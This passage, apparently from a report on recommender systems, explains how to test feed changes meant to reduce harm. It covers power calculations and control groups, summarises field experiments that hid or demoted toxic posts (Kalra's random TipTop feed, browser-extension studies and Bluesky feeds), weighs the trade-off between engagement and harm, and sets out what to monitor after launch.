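Here $r_i$ is the outcome on record $i$, such as minutes watched, and the fraction is the new system's probability of showing item $a_i$ divided by the old system's. Suppose the old system showed a calm news video on 1 visit in 1,000, and the new one would show it on half of all visits. Each recorded viewing then counts 500 times, so one unusually keen viewer can distort the estimate. If the old system never showed the video, the records contain no viewings of it to reweight. Wilm and Normann note that such methods face a trade-off between bias and variance that limits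 their use in large systems.

Offline tests of harm reduction have an even bigger gap. Oak and colleagues moved harmful videos down simulated lists that nobody watched, so their results can't show whether viewers would have stayed longer or closed the app.

### What a sound live test needs

The team should keep each user on one system for the whole test, because habits can't adjust if people switch systems from visit to visit. Before the test starts, it should also write down its main measure of harm, its main measure of engagement, and the results that would count as success. A team that picks afterward from ten unrelated measures has a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect even if the change did nothing.

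For engagement, success usually means a loss no larger than some margin. If the margin is 2%, the whole confidence interval for the change in time spent has to lie above −2%. Finding "no significant difference" is much weaker evidence, because a small test often misses a real loss. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$, each group needs roughly

$$n = \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

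users, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome. Time spent varies enormously between people. If its standard deviation is twice its mean, detecting a 20% change takes 1,600 users per group, a 5% change takes 25,600, and a 1% change takes 640,000. Comparing people with their own earlier use helps. If earlier and later use have a correlation of 0.8, the test needs only 36% as many users. Minors, or any other group that the team wants a separate answer for, need the same numbers again.

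The test also has to run long enough to measure more than users' first reactions. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm.

A second control group is useful when the intervention removes items. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, hid toxic posts from some users and a similar fraction of randomly chosen posts from others. If only the first group changes, a shorter or disrupted feed alone can't explain the difference.

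Researchers outside the platforms can run such tests with a browser extension. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains that the extension intercepts the feed's data and changes what the user sees. The method doesn't need the platform's permission, but *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) points out that it reaches only people who install the extension and can test only changes that are possible from outside the platform. The extensions in the studies below worked only on desktop computers, although most people use social media mainly on their phones.

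### A random feed for two million people

For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with an Indian platform similar to TikTok, which the paper calls TipTop. In February 2023 the platform replaced the personalised feeds of 2 million randomly chosen users with randomly drawn posts, while 6 million control users kept the usual ranking. The users had agreed to such tests in the terms of service and didn't know they were in one. The main analysis covers 231,814 active users of the Hindi-language feed.

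Kalra paid particular attention to abuse of India's Muslim minority, and counted a post as toxic if Google's Perspective classifier scored its text above 0.2. The table gives the average effects over one month.

| Outcome | Change with the random feed |
|---|---|
| Time in the app | −35% |
| Posts viewed | −14% |
| Toxic posts viewed | −27% |
| Toxic posts shared | −20% |
| Chance of sharing a toxic post after viewing it | +18% |

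So users passed on fewer toxic posts, but a larger share of the ones they saw. In Kalra's illustration, someone who sees five toxic posts and shares two has a sharing rate of 40%. If that person then sees two and shares one, the number has halved but the rate has risen to 50%. (Dividing the two totals in the table gives a rise of only 10%, so the 18% is presumably an average of individual users' rates.)

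About half of the fall in toxic views came from people using the app less. Toxic posts made up 7.7% of the posts control users saw (19 of 247), compared with about 6.6% for users with the random feed. This improvement was modest, given that the random feed reduced the time users spent on the app by a third.

The averages also combine opposite effects. The fifth of users who had seen the most toxic content before the test saw 49% fewer toxic posts, viewed 23% fewer posts overall, and shared 34% fewer toxic ones. For the fifth who had seen the least, toxic posts viewed rose from 10 a month to 13, because the old algorithm had been keeping such posts away from them. These users didn't share more toxic posts, however, and they used the app as much as before. A survey of more than 8,000 users after the test found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups.

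Kalra's random feed removed personalisation rather than targeting harm, so the 35% loss doesn't show how much engagement would fall if a recommender only reduced harm. A recommender that kept personalisation and only ranked toxic posts lower would probably lose much less. Kalra's simulations suggest that mixing personalised and diverse posts would reduce the spread of toxic content with less risk of losing users.

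A platform could test such mixtures with an adjustable model like OTTO's. Wilm and Normann describe a "distortion loss", a training term that pushes the model towards giving every item the same probability. The platform could assign different weights on that term to randomly chosen groups of users and find the weight at which use starts to fall.

Kalra estimates that extending the random feed to all TipTop users would have cost about 4 million rupees ($48,000) in advertising revenue in the first month, a surprisingly small amount. The paper's figures imply about 260 fewer toxic views for every rupee lost. Kalra gives 2.5, which is probably the number per paisa, a hundredth of a rupee. Platforms in richer countries earn far more per view, so the same drop in use would cost them more.

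### Hiding toxic posts

A more targeted change is to remove toxic posts and leave the rest of the feed alone. In *Toxic content and user engagement on social media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2025) used an extension to do this for six weeks on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) reports that 742 users installed it. People with the cleaner feeds spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements. Their own posts and comments also became less toxic.

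These results are the most direct evidence that toxic content keeps people engaged, but the researchers don't conclude that people like it. In a separate survey experiment, they found that toxicity makes people curious, and that higher engagement doesn't necessarily mean users are better off. For example, someone may open a furious argument out of curiosity and later regret it.

People with cleaner feeds felt worse in the 2026 study by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues. The study followed 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit, and hid posts and comments with a Perspective score above 0.33 for six weeks. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding random posts had no such effect. Symptoms were still higher six weeks after the main survey.

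Loneliness rose by more than twice as much, at 0.34 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that people learn what their friends and political allies care about even from hostile arguments, and that hiding those arguments leaves people cut off. The pattern across users fits that explanation. The effect on symptoms was 0.21 for people who mainly used X and 0.17 for those who mainly used Facebook, but only 0.01 for people who mainly used Reddit, where communities form around topics rather than personal ties. It was also close to zero for political independents.

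This is one fairly small study of adults who agreed to install an extension, and it needs repeating. It doesn't show that toxic posts are good for people, or that hiding other content, such as encouragement to self-harm, would have the same effect. But it is a clear case of a harm label and an outcome moving in opposite directions. Training a recommender to minimise the Perspective score would have rewarded this change. The researchers propose putting a warning on toxic posts and letting users decide whether to open them, or moderating posts from friends more lightly than posts from influencers.

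### Changing the order

Re-ranking leaves harmful posts available but makes them harder to reach. One way to re-rank is by what people say they want to see. As part of their Twitter audit, Milli and colleagues took the 20 tweets they had collected for each user and picked the ten the user most wanted to see. This list was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's ranking, largely because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. Ranking by stated preferences could therefore reduce hostility by reinforcing echo chambers. Nobody used the list as a live feed, so the study couldn't measure its effect on engagement.

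In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed live feeds on X during the 2024 US election campaign. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of antidemocratic attitudes or partisan hostility, such as support for political violence. A post with at least four counted as hostile. After three days without changes, a browser extension pushed these posts far down the feeds of one group for a week. Co-author Chenyan Jia stresses in Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms’ hidden political power* that the extension removed no posts, partly because of concerns about censorship.

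People in this group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than the control group. Their feelings towards the opposing party warmed by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06), and the effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans. They also reported less anger and sadness in short surveys within the feed, but those differences had disappeared by the final survey. In a parallel experiment, moving more hostile posts up the feed cooled feelings towards the opposing party by 2.5 degrees.

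The 2024 version of the paper reports no significant effect on engagement. But this part of the study had only 727 people, about half in each group. Under the assumptions used earlier, it could reliably detect only a change of about 40% in time spent, or 25% after allowing for people's earlier use. In the raw figures, users with the cleaner feeds engaged less, liking 4.15% of posts instead of 4.96% and resharing 0.46% instead of 0.74%. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the version published in *Science* in 2025 found that people with the cleaner feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes, so a platform that relied on the 2024 result would have wrongly concluded that the change didn't reduce engagement.

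Stray and colleagues ran a much larger and longer test, with 9,386 people over six months from September 2024. Each person had either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives, which changed their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. Two alternatives moved up "bridging" posts, which show qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of these two also moved toxic posts down. The other three each added one kind of new material: credible news, posts that challenge political stereotypes, or political posts likely to interest both Democrats and Republicans.

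The table gives effects in standard deviations. The polarisation measure combines how people feel about each party with how comfortable they are being friends with people on the other side. The experience index comes from survey questions about the previous two weeks on social media, and a negative number means a worse experience.

| Ranking | Polarisation | Experience index |
|---|---|---|
| All five alternatives together | −0.027 | −0.038 |
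| Bridging posts up, toxic posts down | −0.042 | No significant change |
| Added news | −0.044 | −0.068 |
| Posts that challenge stereotypes | No significant change | −0.064 |

All these effects are tiny, and the overall fall in polarisation might not remain statistically significant after a correction for testing ten main outcomes. The researchers found no effect on well-being, so moving toxic posts down may avoid the damage that hiding them did in the mental health study, although the two tests also differed in other ways. The one alternative that reduced toxicity directly is also the most attractive in the table, because it lowered polarisation without significantly worsening users' experience.

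Time spent fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit but rose by 19 seconds on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that not every platform is on the Pareto front between what is good for society and what is good for business. That may be true of X, but the test changed all three feeds at once, so some people may have moved to X from Facebook and Reddit. Others may have had to scroll further to find the posts they wanted.

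The most encouraging result comes from Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. William Brady and colleagues gave 2,000 politically affiliated US users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the same election, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). One feed was chronological, one maximised predicted engagement, and one reduced the influence of extreme users who post constantly. The engagement feed showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it. The third feed contained less toxic material than the engagement feed, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more.

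The engagement feed didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. A company would presumably not keep an engagement algorithm that failed to increase these activities, so this feed is a weak benchmark. Beating it shows that a calmer feed can be pleasant to use, but not that a calmer feed could match the ranking X or Meta has refined over many years.

Descriptions of the third feed also differ. Northwestern University says it made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), it involved no judgement about content and only showed less from the accounts that engagement ranking amplifies. Anyone copying the method needs to know which is right, because the second version would need no harm labels.

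### What the experiments imply for training

These experiments replaced a preference model's ranking, removed items from its output or reordered them, but none trained the model to avoid harm. Kuaishou came closest to testing a trained objective on live users when it lowered the reward for recycled clips. Watch time stayed stable, but recycled clips are a mild form of harm.

The experiments are still relevant because users react to the feed they see, not the method that produced it. The findings on polarisation, loneliness and curiosity should therefore carry over to a trained recommender that produces feeds similar to those of the extensions.

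The effect on engagement is less likely to carry over to a retrained model. An extension that only reorders posts is limited to those the platform sends, which was 30 to 50 at a time in the test by Stray and colleagues. The platform chose those posts to maximise engagement, and the next best harmless post among them may be dull. A retrained model could search the whole catalogue for a harmless post that the user would like just as much, so these tests may overstate the loss. The loss would grow, though, if training also suppressed harmless posts.

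A test on a small fraction of users also can't show how a full launch would affect the platform's own model, which keeps learning from users. During an extension test, the model learns mostly from millions of people with ordinary feeds. After a full launch, it would learn from people who rarely see harmful posts, so its predictions about those posts would gradually become less reliable.

### Is the trade-off real?

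Some researchers think that making feeds safer reduces engagement, so platforms won't make them safe enough without outside pressure. Kalra argues that platforms won't willingly diversify their feeds because they would lose users, and that regulation has to cover several platforms at once because users can switch. Rizzi and Stalinski (2025), in *Toxic Content and Engagement*, argue that promoting toxic content is profitable. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), in *Ranking for Engagement*, reach a similar conclusion with a mathematical model in which giving more weight to likes and shares increases engagement, misinformation and polarisation.

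Others blame the way platforms measure success. Brady told Kellogg Insight that the supposed trade-off "may be overstated", and that focusing on short-term engagement is starting to bring diminishing returns. Stanford University (2026), describing Epstein and colleagues' study of X, reports that as the algorithm gets better at reading people's behaviour, it moves further from what they care about. On this view, a platform that optimised for what people value would become safer and keep its users.

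The experiments support the first group on the direction of the effect. Hiding toxic posts reduced time spent and ads viewed, and moving hostile posts lower in the feed slightly reduced time spent and likes. Engagement ranking also works as its designers intend. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that moving people from a chronological feed to X's algorithm for seven weeks raised their engagement.

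But the loss from a mild change seems to be small. Kalra's model offers a reason. In it, the number of posts a user views falls in proportion to

$$\left(\log\frac{q}{p}\right)^2,$$

where $q$ is the toxic share of the feed and $p$ is the share that suits the user's tastes. An engagement-maximising platform sets $q = p$, so nothing is lost. Cutting toxic content by 10% gives a value of 0.011, and cutting it by half gives 0.48, so the larger cut costs 43 times as much. The exact formula is an assumption, but the general pattern is not peculiar to it. Near the top of any smooth curve, a small step sideways loses very little height.

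Less encouragingly, the same model suggests that users' behaviour would change little. Kalra estimates that a 1% cut in exposure to toxic posts lowers toxic sharing by only 0.16%. At that rate, halving the proportion of toxic posts in someone's feed would reduce the proportion of toxic posts among those they share by about 10%. The estimate assumes that tastes are fixed, so it would be too low if people gradually lost interest in what they no longer saw.

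The second group's stronger claim, that platforms would do better in the long run, has little support so far. After several months with the new rankings, participants in Stray and colleagues' test reported slightly worse experiences and still spent less time on Facebook and Reddit. Bluesky users enjoyed their feeds more only after the election, and only in comparison with the researchers' own engagement feed. None of these experiments ran a proper test of the claim, which would train one model on clicks and another on return visits or survey answers, run both for several months, and compare the harm.

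Reducing harm seems to lower engagement, slightly at first and more steeply as the reductions get larger. Platforms could probably make the first reductions without losing much engagement, but harm is still common, which suggests that many haven't. Even a small loss can lead a company to reject a change. In 2020, Facebook chose a weaker demotion because the stronger one reduced visits. Outside pressure therefore matters for large reductions, and perhaps for small ones too. That pressure would be easier to apply if platforms had to publish the results of their own tests, since only they can detect a 1% change.

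### What to watch after launch

A system that passes its live test can still get worse. Because classifiers can miss new kinds of harm, the measured rate can fall while the true rate rises. For example, if measured harm falls from 3% to 2% in the six months after launch, but the share of harmful posts that the classifier catches drops from 80% to 50%, true harm has risen from 3.75% to 4%, assuming the classifier makes no false alarms. The team can detect this by having people label a fresh random sample every month. Relabelling some old posts at the same time shows whether the labellers' standards have shifted.

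Creators also adapt, though they had no reason to in Kalra's test, because only 1% of users had the random feed. After a full launch, everyone who posts has an incentive to make posts that the new ranking favors. Stray and colleagues expect this to help, because journalists and politicians would write more constructively to reach an audience. But people who profit from harmful posts may learn which words and images the classifier misses. A comparison with a control group that keeps the old ranking won't measure either effect, because both groups see posts from the same pool. Launching in one language or country before the others gives a better comparison.

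Displacement is harder to see because it happens on other services. Rizzi and Stalinski warn that regulation pushes users towards less regulated spaces, and in Kalra's survey the people who had seen the most toxic content reported spending more time on other apps. Control users on TipTop saw about 2.7 toxic posts an hour. Over a month, people with the random feed saw five fewer toxic posts but also spent 2.5 fewer hours on the app. If they had spent all of that time on an equally toxic app, they would have seen nearly seven toxic posts, more than cancelling out the reduction. A platform can't log what people do elsewhere, but it can survey a panel of volunteers, including some who have left.

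The team should decide before launch which results it will act on. The margins below are invented, and a real team would set them according to how serious the harm is.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Human-labelled harm is clearly above the limit for any group | Switch that group to its fallback feed immediately |
| Surveys show anxiety or loneliness at least 0.1 standard deviations higher than in the control group | Stop the launch and return to the last version that passed its audit |
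| The classifier catches 10 percentage points less of the harm that people find | Stop automatic retraining and correct the labels |
| Time spent falls by more than 2%, but harm is also lower | Look for a milder version that still meets the harm limit |

A rise in serious harm should trigger an automatic rollback even before the team understands the cause, but a fall in engagement shouldn't, because the old system may be over the harm limit. For the same reason, it's hard to justify keeping minors on a feed known to be more harmful just to preserve a control group. Launching in some regions a few weeks before others provides a comparison without denying anyone the safer feed for long.

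The version the team would roll back to also needs maintenance. After six months out of use, a model has not been trained on recent posts, and its filter thresholds are based on old data. The team should keep retraining it in the background and auditing its output so that it is safe to use if something goes wrong.
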